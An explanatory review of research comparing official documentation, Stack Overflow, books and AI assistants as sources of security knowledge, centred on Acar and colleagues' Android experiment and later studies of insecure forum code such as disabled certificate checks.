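# Comparing AI assistants with documentation and forums as sources of security knowledge

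## What counts as a source of security knowledge, and how is its effect on code measured?

Software developers look up security questions in books, in official documentation (the reference pages and guides that the makers of a platform or library publish), and on forums (public question-and-answer sites, especially Stack Overflow, where users post, comment and vote). In recent years they have also asked AI assistants, which are programs built on a large language model that answer questions or write code on request, in a chat window or inside a code editor. Any of these is a source of security knowledge when the advice or code a developer takes from it affects how well a program protects its data. To measure that effect, researchers give developers a task, control which sources they may consult, and grade the code.

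Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave Android developers one such task in an experiment. The developer has to switch an app's connection to its server from plain HTTP to HTTPS, the encrypted version. When the developer runs the changed app, it fails with an error because it connects to locationtracker.org, but the server's certificate is for secure.locationtracker.org. The official documentation contains a safe fix, which the developer has to find and adapt. On a forum, the developer may find a few lines to copy that switch off certificate checking. Today the developer could also paste the error message into an AI assistant and get back either kind of code. With either fix, the error goes away and the app works.

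### Certificates, hashes and salts

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a connection, but it does little good if the app has connected to the wrong server. So a company that runs a server applies for a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that phones and browsers already trust. The certificate is a signed statement that ties a domain name to a public key, and the server keeps the matching private key secret. When an app connects, it should check that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that the certificate has not expired, that the name on it matches the name the app asked for, and that the server can prove it holds the private key.

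An app that skips these checks still encrypts its traffic, but it may be encrypting it for an attacker. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone who controls a café's wifi, for example, can answer in the server's place with a certificate they made themselves, read the traffic and pass it on to the real server without either side noticing. Skipping only the name check is nearly as bad, because the attacker can present a valid certificate for some other domain. Acar and colleagues counted a solution as insecure if it accepted the certificate whatever the domain. They counted several others as secure: making an exception for this one mismatched name, "pinning" (telling the app to expect this particular certificate), or insisting that the server's owner get a certificate with the correct name.

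Password storage is the other standard test. A careful site runs each password through a hash function and stores only the output, a fixed-length string that nobody can practically turn back into the password. At login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the database has to guess likely passwords and hash each one until one matches.

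Salting forces a thief to repeat the guessing for every account. The site generates a random value, the salt, for each user, mixes it into the password before hashing, and stores it beside the hash. Without salts, two users with the same password have the same hash, and a thief can look both up in a ready-made table of common passwords. The hash function also affects how fast a thief can guess. Bcrypt and Argon2 are deliberately slow, whereas a graphics card can try billions of guesses a second against an old, fast function such as MD5. Salted MD5 is therefore still a poor way to store passwords, and a developer who has only half understood the advice can easily end up with it.

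### What the graders look for

An app that accepts every certificate has a vulnerability, a flaw in code that an attacker could use to read, change or disrupt what should be protected. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue that gives each type of software weakness a number. Improper certificate validation is CWE-295, and hashing without a salt is CWE-759. Research teams can use these numbers to confirm that they are counting the same mistake. The numbers identify only the type of weakness, because the damage a particular instance can do depends on the program around it.

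Switching off certificate checks is also an example of API misuse. An API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs, and API misuse means calling those functions in a way that removes the protection the library would otherwise give. In this case, the library checks certificates by default, and the developer has disabled the check. Many vulnerabilities don't involve API misuse. For example, a shop's website might show one customer's orders to another because nobody wrote code to check whose orders they were.

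Studies measure whether code works as well as whether it is secure. A functional solution is code that runs and does the task set, whether or not it is secure. Acar and colleagues graded security only for functional solutions, and Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, build the same rule into their software for running such comparisons. The rule is sensible, since code that doesn't work neither protects nor exposes anything, but it makes percentages easy to misread. Suppose ten developers use source A, and four of them produce working code, all of it secure. Ten others use source B, and eight produce working code, six of them securely. Source A looks better if we count only functional solutions, because 100% of them are secure, compared with 75% for B. But B has the higher functional-and-secure rate, which is the share of all attempted tasks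 that end in code that both works and is secure, at 60% compared with 40% for A. This rate is usually more informative for anyone choosing a source, because a developer whose code does not work will look elsewhere.

The wording of the task also affects what an experiment measures. A security instruction is an explicit request in the task to make the code secure. Acar and colleagues deliberately left it out, reasoning that security is usually a secondary concern for people trying to get an app working, although a task about HTTPS hints at security anyway. An experiment without the instruction measures whether a source leads people to write secure code when they may not be thinking about security, while one with it is closer to a test of whether they can write secure code at all. The instruction also matters in studies of AI assistants, because participants who have read it may well type it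 into the prompt.

### Three ways to grade code, and what each misses

Manual review is the oldest method. In the Android experiment, two people independently scored the solutions and settled their disagreements by discussion. Human reviewers can consider what a program is for, so they can accept an exception for one named server but reject the same exception for all servers. The work is slow, and Egli and Balebako cite research in which its effectiveness varied widely. A second reviewer can catch the first one's slips, but not a flaw that neither of them knows about.

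Static analysis tools check code against a list of rules without running it. Ruff, the Python checker that Egli and Balebako use, has more than 800 rules. These tools are fast and give repeatable results, so they are useful for checking thousands of samples. They miss problems that no rule describes, that depend on context, or that appear only when the program runs. They also raise false alarms. For example, MD5 is a bad choice for passwords but may be harmless for spotting duplicate files, and a simple rule flags both uses.

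Some static measures are even more indirect. Egli and Balebako's framework records the length of functions and their cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code, because earlier research linked long, complex code to vulnerabilities. That link may hold across a large program, but these measures are no use for the certificate task, where the worst possible answer can be a single line that returns "true" for every server name and would be rated as short and simple.

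The remaining option is to run the program. Ordinary tests check that it gives the right output, and fuzzing feeds it large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it fails. In an attack test, the tester tries to break in. In the HTTPS task, the unsafe app passes an ordinary test because it connects to its server, but an attack test with a forged certificate exposes the flaw. Running code reveals only the problems that the inputs trigger. Logging in works the same with salted and unsalted passwords, so a tester who never opens the database will not learn which kind the site stores.

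Egli and Balebako also mention using language models as graders and warn that these can hallucinate. In a study of AI assistants, the grader may also overlook the same security flaws as the assistant.

Every grading method makes errors, which matter most in a comparison when they affect some sources more than others. If a scanner misses a fifth of the vulnerabilities in every group, the totals will be too low but the ranking will probably still be right. But if its rules cover well-known forum snippets better than the less familiar mistakes in AI-written code, the assistant will look safer than it is. Grading the same code with two methods is a reasonable precaution.

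### Source-only and added-tool comparisons

Comparing code from people who prefer Stack Overflow with code from people who prefer documentation would not settle which source is better, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as experience. *Domain expertise still wanted* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of almost 900 people in which 36% of early-career developers turned to AI first when learning something. Among experienced developers, 30% started with technical documentation and 29% with AI.

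Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which source. With enough people, experience, skill and patience should then spread roughly evenly over the groups. Acar and colleagues used round-robin assignment, a similar method in which each new participant joins the next group in rotation. It works about as well if the order in which people turn up is unrelated to their ability.

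The sources each group may use determine what the experiment can show. In a source-only comparison, each group may use only one source. In the Android experiment, one group could use only the official documentation, one only Stack Overflow and one only two books, while a fourth could choose freely. This design shows how depending on a particular source affects people's code, but it is less realistic because developers at work can always turn to another source.

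In an added-tool comparison, every group may use the web and one group also gets an AI assistant. This measures the effect of adding an assistant to the resources people already have, which is what an employer wants to know when deciding whether to buy licences. Most trials of AI assistants take this form, including the experiment by Perry and colleagues with a 2022 version of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. According to Egli and Balebako's summary, participants who had the assistant wrote less secure code.

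An added-tool result doesn't show whether AI is better than documentation, because the group without the assistant may have used documentation, forums or blogs, and the group with it may have used some of the same sources. If the two groups write equally secure code, the assistant might be as good as the documentation, or it might be worse than the documentation but better than the forum answers it also replaced, so that the two effects cancel. Records of which pages people visited help to narrow this down, but only a source-only comparison with an AI group would test it directly.

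Some studies compare code written by a model with code written by people, without having developers use the model. Egli and Balebako argue that both sides need the same instructions and conditions, and that studies often don't meet this requirement. One study of more than 500,000 Python and Java samples gave the models a description and function header extracted from the finished human code, which is arguably a different task from the one the humans started with. Even a fair comparison of this type would provide little evidence about an assistant as a source of security knowledge, because no developer reads the answer and decides what to do with it.

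### How many developers use each source

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents to the company's annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The often-quoted 84% for 2025 includes people who only planned to use them. That year, more respondents still used documentation to learn to code (68%) than Stack Overflow (51%) or AI tools (44%), according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). In the same survey, 82% visited Stack Overflow at least several times a month.

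Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents search online when they need an answer and 70% ask an AI. On a separate question about where to find specific answers, 72% chose colleagues, 63% the code itself and 60% documentation. Because the questions differ, these figures do not establish that AI has overtaken documentation. Online search is also not a distinct source, since a search can lead to a manual, a forum thread or an AI-written summary.

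In the February survey, which Stack Overflow designed with OpenAI, only 1% of respondents used AI alone, while 58% used both AI and technical documentation and 50% used AI and Stack Overflow. A comparison that adds AI to other sources is therefore closer to how people work. According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of developers trust AI output when they can easily verify it. That rule is good for most code but weak for security, because the easy check is to run the app, and an app still runs with certificate checking switched off.

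All these percentages need some caution. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. So its regular users are probably overrepresented. The question about AI use also changed in 2026, which makes that year hard to compare with earlier ones.

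The monthly number of new questions on Stack Overflow, which does not depend on who answers a survey, fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports these counts from the site's public database, the Stack Exchange Data Explorer. The yearly total was about 2.18 million in 2016, 1.34 million in 2022, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. The database leaves out deleted questions, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

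AI assistants are an obvious possible cause of the decline in questions, but not the only one. PPC Land also cites complaints about hostile moderation that go back years before ChatGPT. Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the decline started long before generative AI, and that a moderators' strike in 2023 makes the later data harder to interpret. The yearly totals partly support this. Questions fell by almost two fifths between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, but they then fell by more than nine tenths in three years.

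The number of readers may not have fallen as far as the number of questions. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16% visit more often to check the sources of AI answers. In its reply to talk of its demise, reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that AI developers train their models on its content, so a developer who asks an assistant about a certificate error may get an answer that originated on the forum. The archive is also ageing, with about half a percent of its roughly 24 million questions dating from 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. A developer limited to Stack Overflow today would therefore mostly be reading advice written for older versions of the software.

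## What did the 2016 Android experiment find about documentation, forums and books?

Before running their experiment, Acar and colleagues surveyed Android developers about where they looked for help. They emailed a random sample of 50,000 developers listed in Google Play, and 295 completed the survey between April and October 2015. Fewer than 1% completed it, so the answers may not be typical of Android developers.

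About half of the respondents (144) had written apps that use HTTPS, and 74 had used encryption to store data. Most of those who had looked up certificates or encryption said they did so much as they would for any other programming problem, usually with a search engine or Stack Overflow. Permissions, which an Android app needs to do things like read the user's contacts, were different. Of the developers who had looked them up, 41% used the official documentation, compared with 30% for search engines and 29% for Stack Overflow. Acar and colleagues suggest this is because permissions are specific to Android.

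A survey can show which sources developers use, but not how those sources affect their code, so the team ran a laboratory experiment. They presented it at a conference in 2016 and in a magazine article in 2017. Some groups could use only one type of source, either documentation, forums or books, while another group could use any source. AI assistants did not exist yet, but the design could be extended to them by adding one more group.

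### Fifty-four developers and four tasks

The team recruited 54 people in and around Washington, DC, and in two German university towns. Each had taken a course in Android development or had at least a year's experience in it, and each had answered at least three of five test questions correctly. Most (89%) were full-time or part-time students.

The free-choice group could use any website and the two books that the book group had. *Pro Android 4* is a general programming guide, and *Android Security Internals* is about security. The researchers checked beforehand that every source contained a secure solution to every task.

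Participants worked on a half-built app that records how much time its user spends in places such as home and work. They did four tasks in random order, including the HTTPS task with the mismatched certificate. They had 20 to 30 minutes for each task and were given no instructions about security.

The storage task was to save the user's login name and password on the phone. Android lets an app keep such data in a private area that other apps cannot open, and the graders accepted this as secure. An insecure solution put the password on the SD card or marked the stored data as "world readable", which let other apps read it.

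Another task was to let other apps by the same developer call one of this app's services, a component that does work in the background. Android developers sign their apps with a private key, so one secure solution is to accept calls only from apps signed with the same key. The insecure solution is to set a flag that exports the service, which opens it to every app on the phone.

The fourth task was to make a button call customer support. An app can open the phone's dialler with the number filled in and let the user press "call", which needs no permission. It can also place the call itself, which requires permission to make calls. The graders counted the second approach as insecure because the app requests a permission the task doesn't require. This is a much milder fault than accepting any certificate, but the two count equally in the results.

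### Documentation did best on security, but only among working solutions

Participants with the official documentation completed 40% of their tasks, compared with 67% for Stack Overflow and 66% for books. If the source made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between documentation and Stack Overflow would appear about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). The statistical model did not treat the four results from each person as independent.

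The team then graded the functional solutions for security, and the order changed. With documentation, 18 of 21 functional solutions were secure (86%), compared with 27 of 37 for books (73%), 19 of 29 for free choice (66%) and 18 of 35 for Stack Overflow (51%). Documentation (p = 0.005) and books (p = 0.01) did significantly better than Stack Overflow. The difference between Stack Overflow and free choice was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

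Acar and colleagues concluded that official documentation is secure but hard to use, while Stack Overflow is easier to use but often leads to insecure code. The US National Security Agency named the study the best scientific cybersecurity paper of 2016. According to the award's results page, SoS-VO's *5th Annual Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition*, the judges valued how the experiment controlled other factors to measure the effect of the information source.

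People tend to shorten the finding when they repeat it. According to the team's project page, the University of Maryland's *Improving Developers’ Privacy and Security Decisionmaking*, developers using Stack Overflow "performed worse on security tasks" than those using the documentation. That summary omits that the security grades cover only code that worked, and that the documentation group failed most of its tasks.

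### Counting the failed tasks

The magazine article by Acar and colleagues does not give the share of tasks that ended in working, secure code, but multiplying its two percentages does. With documentation, 40% of tasks ended in working code and 86% of those solutions were secure, so about 34% of all tasks met both criteria. The same calculation gives 34% for Stack Overflow and 48% for books. Subtracting these results from the share of tasks with working code gives the share that ended in working but insecure code.

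| Source allowed | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 34% | 6% | 60% |
| Stack Overflow | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Two books | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| Free choice | 37% | 19% | 44% |

The sizes of two groups are somewhat uncertain. The Stack Overflow group's 35 functional solutions, at a rate of 67%, imply 52 tasks, or 13 people, but Acar and colleagues also refer to 14 Stack Overflow participants. With 14, the Stack Overflow row would read 32%, 30% and 38%. The free-choice row also assumes 13 people, but with 14 its functional-and-secure rate would be 34%. The overall pattern is the same either way.

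In this experiment, limiting people to the documentation led to less insecure code than limiting them to Stack Overflow, but not to more secure code. Each group wrote 18 secure, functional solutions. The Stack Overflow group also wrote 17 solutions that worked but were insecure, while the documentation group wrote only three of these and left far more tasks unfinished.

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful* (2017), a study of code copied from the forum, describes the Stack Overflow group's code as "the most functional but also the most insecure". This is accurate whether or not failed tasks are counted. The paper also describes the documentation group's code as more secure, which is true only when secure solutions are measured as a proportion of working ones.

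### Why grading only working code is a problem

The source affects who finishes, so grading only functional solutions may mean comparing different kinds of people, even if the groups were similar at the start.

A participant who doesn't understand certificates could lower the security percentage for Stack Overflow but not for the documentation. In the Stack Overflow group, this person might find a snippet that turns off the certificate check, paste it in and get the app working, and the graders would record an insecure solution. In the documentation group, the same person might read for half an hour and run out of time, so the graders would record no security result.

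The filter can also remove careful people. In the HTTPS task, 20 of the 54 participants mentioned security while thinking aloud, and nine of them later abandoned the task as too difficult or too time-consuming for a study. The security percentages exclude these nine, although they had noticed the problem the task was meant to test. The totals alone do not show whether the filter removed mostly careful participants or mostly confused ones, or whether it widened or narrowed the measured gap between documentation and Stack Overflow.

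Easier tasks may also be overrepresented among the finished ones. If the documentation group mostly completed tasks whose simplest solution is safe, its 86% would partly reflect which tasks it finished.

Comparisons that include every task avoid this problem. The difference in working but insecure code, 6% against 33%, is unlikely to be due to chance. A rough test on the counts gives a p-value of around 0.001, though it overstates the certainty because it treats each person's four tasks as independent. The higher rate of functional and secure code for books is much less certain. The same test, comparing books with documentation, gives a p-value of about 0.15.

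How much the documentation's low rate of insecure code protects users depends on what developers do when they fail to finish a task with it. If they leave the feature out or ask a competent colleague, their failure protects the app's users. But they may go to Stack Overflow and paste in an unsafe snippet, and the app is then as insecure as if they had started there. In exit interviews, 92% of the documentation group said they would have done better with other resources, and participants in this group and the book group particularly wanted Stack Overflow or a search engine.

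### What people did when they could choose

Everyone in the free-choice group began every attempt with a Google search, unsurprisingly, since Google was the browser's homepage. They all opened at least one page of the official documentation, and all but one visited Stack Overflow. Excluding Google's own pages, documentation made up 50% to 85% of the pages each participant visited, except for one person who used almost nothing else. Stack Overflow accounted for only 10% to 40% for most participants.

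Although they read a lot of documentation, their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. Acar and colleagues partly explain this by what they saw participants do, which was to spend some time on the documentation and then, as the deadline approached, often copy a snippet from Stack Overflow. Counting page visits would therefore have been a misleading way to judge which source shaped the code, since a participant could read many pages of documentation and still use code from a single forum answer.

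The groups also searched differently. Over the four tasks, Stack Overflow participants made 23 queries and opened 53 different pages on average, compared with 15 queries and 35 pages for the documentation group. The free-choice group made 21 queries but opened only 36 pages. Acar and colleagues noticed that people using the documentation were more likely to browse its table of contents, while those on Stack Overflow more often landed on an unhelpful page and started again.

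Only four participants used the word "secure" or "security" in a query. In 79% of tasks, participants did not mention security while thinking aloud. When interviewers asked afterwards, participants said they had considered it in 60% of tasks, but this figure is probably too high because they could tell which answer would look better. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure. This supports the view that the groups wrote different code because of what they found in their sources, not because one source made people think about security more often.

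Participants' comments during the sessions help explain the failures. Those with documentation or books could often describe the secure solution, and sometimes wrote it out in outline, but couldn't turn it into working code. One book user had nearly finished but did not know where in the program to put the permission. Stack Overflow users had plenty of code but little explanation. Some recognised that a snippet was unsafe and used it anyway, including one who said, "I know this is a very bad idea". Better warnings would not have helped that participant much, at least in a laboratory where no real users were at risk.

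### The forum threads they read

The researchers also examined all 139 Stack Overflow threads that the Stack Overflow and free-choice participants had visited. Only 41 were relevant to the tasks. Of these, 35 had useful answers and 20 contained code that a developer could paste straight into an app.

Ten of the 20 threads with code offered only insecure snippets, seven offered only secure ones and three had both. The insecure snippets included ready-made code that accepts every certificate. Only three of the ten insecure-only threads discussed the security implications. However, 23 of the 41 relevant threads linked to secure material elsewhere. A patient reader could often have followed a link from an unsafe answer to a safe one, but participants had only 20 or 30 minutes, which gave them a good reason to copy the code already in the thread.

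Upvotes were a weak guide to whether a thread's code was secure. Threads with secure code had a median of 145 upvotes, compared with 14 for those with insecure code, but there were so few threads that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The effect of including code at all was clearer. Threads with snippets had a median of 12 upvotes, and threads without them 2.5. Threads that discussed security implications were also more popular than those that did not (p = 0.03).

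In the abstract of the 2016 conference paper *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Mazurek reports that 25% of the 139 threads were helpful and 17% had secure snippets. The 25% matches 35 of the 139 threads, but the 17% matches the seven threads that had only secure code as a share of the 41 relevant threads. Ten threads had at least one secure snippet, which is 24% of the relevant threads and 7% of all those visited.

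These counts describe the forum as it was when the participants used it. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, found that some features of the site's code change over time in ways that can affect the results of earlier research. The same searches might turn up better or worse answers today.

### Did the same mistakes reach published apps?

The team scanned a random sample of 200,000 apps from Google Play to see whether the laboratory tasks resembled real programming. According to Mazurek's abstract, 93.6% of the apps used at least one of the API calls that participants had used in the experiment. This mainly shows that the tasks involved ordinary parts of Android. It doesn't measure how many apps were insecure, because many of these calls have safe uses.

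The team also found many of the participants' security errors in published apps, and suggested that these too might have come from Stack Overflow. The scan cannot confirm this, because a finished app does not record where its developer found a piece of code, and some of the code may belong to a library that the developer never read. Studies that match forum snippets to apps can provide better evidence of where the code came from.

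Certificate mistakes were still common several years later. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (2020) reported vulnerable certificate-checking code in 5,511 of the 15,000 apps scanned, or 37%. The researchers attributed most of the problems to poor support for developers, weak checks by Google Play and official documentation that did not make the risks clear. Official documentation therefore does not always lead to secure code, even if the documentation group did well in the laboratory.

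### How far the results extend

Each group had only 13 or 14 people. The security figure for documentation comes from 21 solutions, so if the graders had marked two of the secure ones insecure, it would have fallen from 86% to 76%. With samples this small, the exact percentages are unreliable, though a difference as large as the one between documentation and Stack Overflow can still be meaningful.

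The high proportion of students may matter less for security than one would expect. The 14 participants who were working as programmers, or had recently done so, completed a median of three tasks, compared with two for everyone else, but the median percentage of functional solutions that were secure was 67% in both groups. Acar, Stransky and colleagues, in *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users*, likewise found no significant differences between students and non-students, or between professional developers and others. Acar (2021) later summarized this research in *Human Factors in Secure Software Development*, concluding that studies of students can produce meaningful insights, but also finding that experience can improve security.

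Fourteen professionals are too few to support a firm conclusion, particularly as only two were in the documentation group. The book group had four, but this imbalance would explain only roughly two percentage points of the 26-point gap between the two groups' functional rates, because professionals completed only about 0.7 more tasks each on average.

The result for books has a more serious limitation, because the researchers chose the two books and one was a specialist security text. The other groups had to find the relevant advice in a large website. The book group's good results may therefore owe more to the small, well-chosen selection than to the use of books. They are still impressive, given that only six of the group's 14 members had ever used a book while programming. Only one participant in the free-choice group consulted a book, though.

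Time pressure could have affected the comparison between documentation and Stack Overflow the most. Documentation users often understood what they needed to do but had trouble writing the code. With two hours, some of them would probably have finished, and the documentation's functional-and-secure rate might have risen above Stack Overflow's. But they might also have found more insecure ways to make the app work. The tie at 34% comes from tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, which is realistic for a developer with a deadline that afternoon but not for all security work.

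The researchers picked four Android tasks in areas where developers were known to make mistakes, and made sure that each task had an insecure solution that worked. So the 33% rate of insecure code in the Stack Overflow group is not an estimate of how often forum users write insecure code in general.

Acar and colleagues considered asking Stack Overflow to add security ratings to its answers, but few users have the expertise to give them. They also doubted that a separate site run by experts would work, because developers who don't realise they have a security problem would not visit it. They mainly recommended adding secure, ready-to-copy examples to the official documentation, based on the questions developers ask on forums. This fits the failures in the experiment, since many documentation users knew what they wanted the code to do and lacked only the code.

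## Does other research confirm that the source shapes the security of code?

Other research mostly confirms that the source shapes the security of code, though some of the best-known figures are weaker evidence than they look. Since the Android experiment, researchers have searched published apps for code from forums, graded hundreds of forum answers, and changed what developers found when they looked for help. None of these studies involved an AI assistant.

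### Forum code in published apps

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful*, by Felix Fischer and colleagues, describes the largest search of apps. From a complete copy of the forum made in March 2016, they extracted 3,834 different snippets of Android code that used security functions. They labelled 1,360 of these by hand and used them to train a classifier, which classed 1,161 of the full set (about 30%) as insecure. The true share may be a little higher, since the classifier missed 19 of 84 insecure snippets in its best test run.

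They then looked for matching code in 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play. They found security-related snippets in 200,672 apps (15.4%), and 196,403 of those (97.9%) contained at least one insecure snippet. Both percentages are often quoted, but the 97.9% is a share of the apps with matching code, not of all apps or all forum snippets. Of all the apps scanned, 15.0% contained an insecure snippet.

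One snippet accounts for most of this total. It is an empty "trust manager", the part of an app that decides whether to accept a server's certificate. Because it contains no checks, it accepts every certificate. The team found it in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941, or 3.4% of the apps scanned. Every trust manager has to use the same function names, and an empty one contains almost nothing else to compare, so the matching software counted it as a copy of the snippet whether the developer had taken it from Stack Overflow, found it on a blog or written it unaided.

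Most of the matches were also to code in questions. Of the 200,672 apps, 198,347 contained code that appears in a forum question, and only 40,786 contained code that appears in an answer. People often post their own faulty code to ask what is wrong with it, so some of this code was probably in circulation before it reached the forum.

The researchers accept that the shared code on Stack Overflow and in the apps could have come from a third site. They think this is unlikely because developers rely so heavily on Stack Overflow and because snippets with more views turned up in more apps. Among insecure snippets from questions, the quarter found in the most apps averaged 2,792 views, compared with 1,373 for the quarter found in the fewest. But code that was popular everywhere would show the same pattern. The scan shows that Stack Overflow and the apps shared a lot of unsafe code, but not how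 often developers got it from Stack Overflow.

### Can readers pick out the safe answers?

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) graded Java code from Stack Overflow answers by hand. To keep the sample manageable, they included only code that appeared at least twice in similar form. This left 1,429 answers about security, of which 644 (45%) were insecure. The share is higher than the 30% in the app study partly because the samples differ, and perhaps also because the graders were stricter. For example, they rejected code that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function, to protect login details, while the earlier reviewers accepted it.

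The share of insecure answers varied greatly by topic. The table shows each topic's share and the number of apps in which the 2017 scan found matching code.

| Topic | Forum answers that were insecure | Apps with an insecure match | Apps with a secure match |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS connections | 70% | 183,268 | 441 |
| Random numbers | 48% | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 46% | 21,239 | 19,452 |
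| Hashing | 29% | 14 | 4,012 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 6% | 114 | 698 |

The topics with the worst answers also had the worst apps, although the empty trust manager accounts for most of the HTTPS row. We would expect this if developers copied code without being able to tell good from bad, but also if forum users and app developers had picked up the same habits.

A forum answer's score is almost no guide to whether its code is secure. Insecure answers had a higher mean score than secure ones (14 against 5), which people sometimes cite as evidence that forum users prefer insecure code, but the difference is nowhere near statistically significant (p = 0.97). A few very popular posts can raise a mean, and the test, which compared the ranking of all the posts, showed no general tendency. In the much smaller set of threads from the Android experiment, votes favored secure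 answers, but that difference wasn't significant either.

The forum's other signals were not much better guides to security. The person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted, but 239 of the 536 accepted answers (45%) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Users with a reputation of at least 20,000 points did somewhat better, but 71 of their 208 answers (34%) were insecure.

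Warnings were rare even for the worst code. The largest group of similar insecure snippets consisted of 32 that bypassed certificate errors, and askers had accepted 13 of the answers containing them. One answer warned against using the code in a real product, and six had a comment that mentioned the flaw. The other 25 had no warning.

Safe and unsafe code can also look almost identical. One experienced user had posted two versions of the same encryption code, one with the setting "AES/CFB" and one with "AES/ECB". AES is a standard way to encrypt data, but in ECB mode it turns identical blocks into identical output, so patterns in the original data remain visible. The user had given each asker the mode they wanted without mentioning this weakness. A reader who did not already know about the weakness would have had no reason to prefer either version.

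### Changing what developers find

Scans and gradings can't show whether the same developers would have written safer code if they had found better examples. To test that, researchers have to change the examples and keep everything else the same.

Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, tested whether the source affects the security of code by changing the order of search results. They first asked 192 developers to search for help with AES encryption. They estimated a 23% chance that one of the top three results led to insecure code on Stack Overflow, compared with 9% for secure code. The top three results received 79% of the clicks.

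They then recruited 218 developers through GitHub, a site for sharing code, and gave them three small Java tasks: choosing an encryption method, generating a key, and generating an initialisation vector (a random value that makes the same message encrypt differently each time). The researchers did not mention security. They randomly gave 100 people a search box with Google's normal ranking and 118 people a modified one that moved insecure Stack Overflow pages down and secure ones up, with complete, safe examples at the top.

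Among the Stack Overflow results that the team had graded, 69% of those shown to the control group were insecure, compared with 17% of those shown to the group whose search used the new ranking. Yet the overall difference in the security of the two groups' code was close to zero and not statistically significant.

Only participants who searched more than the median appeared to benefit from the modified ranking. They averaged 1.9 secure solutions out of three, while those who had the same ranking but searched less averaged 1.6. Control participants averaged about 1.6 however much they searched. In the team's statistical model, the link between searching and security was significant in the modified-ranking group (p < 0.05).

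The paper's abstract overstates the findings when it says that participants with the modified search engine submitted more secure and functional results. The researchers assigned the rankings at random, but participants decided how often to search, so the heavy searchers in one group may have differed from those in the other. People with the modified ranking were also less likely overall to produce working code. In that group, 19 people produced only one working solution, compared with nine in the control group. The researchers attribute the lower overall rate to these 19 people, who had searched unusually little. They may be right, but safe examples may also be harder to get working, as was the case with the documentation in the Android experiment.

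An earlier experiment found larger effects with far fewer people. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) built a modified version of Stack Overflow. It put warnings on insecure snippets, linked to safer alternatives, moved secure posts up in the search results and showed a reminder to anyone who copied insecure code. Twenty-seven people, mostly students, had an hour for five Java tasks and could look for help only on Stack Overflow. Sixteen used the modified forum and 11 used the ordinary one.

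The modified forum made code significantly more secure across the five tasks combined (p < 0.01) and had no significant effect on whether the code worked. Two tasks accounted for most of the improvement. For generating an encryption key, 85% of solutions were secure with the modified forum and 40% without it. For writing a trust manager that accepts only one certificate, the figures were 77% and 33%. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for both differences, which is hard to reconcile with such small groups. Counts that fit the percentages give p-values of roughly 0.03 and 0.04, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

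Good examples and warnings did not prevent every failure. In one task, participants had to choose a secure version of the protocol behind HTTPS, and everyone in the modified-forum group who failed had copied a snippet that the forum clearly marked as insecure. In the initialisation vector task, four insecure solutions came from snippets that the classifier had wrongly recommended. In the other insecure solutions, participants combined safe snippets into unsafe code by taking the line that sets up the vector from one snippet and filling it with an empty array from another.

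Developers mostly needed help finding the secure code that was already on Stack Overflow. The team's software compared 6,442 insecure functions from the forum with the secure ones there, and found a secure function with the same purpose for 6,402 of them.

### Documentation with and without usable examples

Official documentation varies in quality too. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) studied 256 Python developers who each used one of five cryptography libraries. The researchers assigned the libraries at random, though they later sent more people to the conditions with the most dropouts. They asked participants to rely on the library's own documentation if possible. The tasks strongly hinted at security, since the imaginary app was for people whose devices might be confiscated and hacked. Each library came with its own documentation, so the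 experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the library from that of its documentation.

Keyczar, a simple library with poor documentation, produced the same pattern as the documentation group in the Android experiment. Its users completed only 23 of 91 tasks, but 18 of those solutions were secure. This means 20% of the tasks had solutions that were both functional and secure, excluding the many people who gave up before the end. Users of PyCrypto, a more complicated library with better documentation, wrote much more working code, but a far smaller share of it was secure.

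Acar and colleagues concluded that thorough documentation with easy examples could make up for a complicated library in getting code to work, but not in making it secure. The documentation's content helps explain this. PyCrypto's example used AES in the weak ECB mode and a plain text string as the key, and PyCrypto users were the most likely to skip the step that turns a password into a proper key.

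The documentation for another library, cryptography.io, described a good function for this step near its main encryption example, and participants did very well on the step. However, they used a fixed salt more often than users of the other libraries, even though the example generated a random one. The documentation did not explain why the salt had to be random, which makes it easier for a developer to change that part of the example without knowing that it matters.

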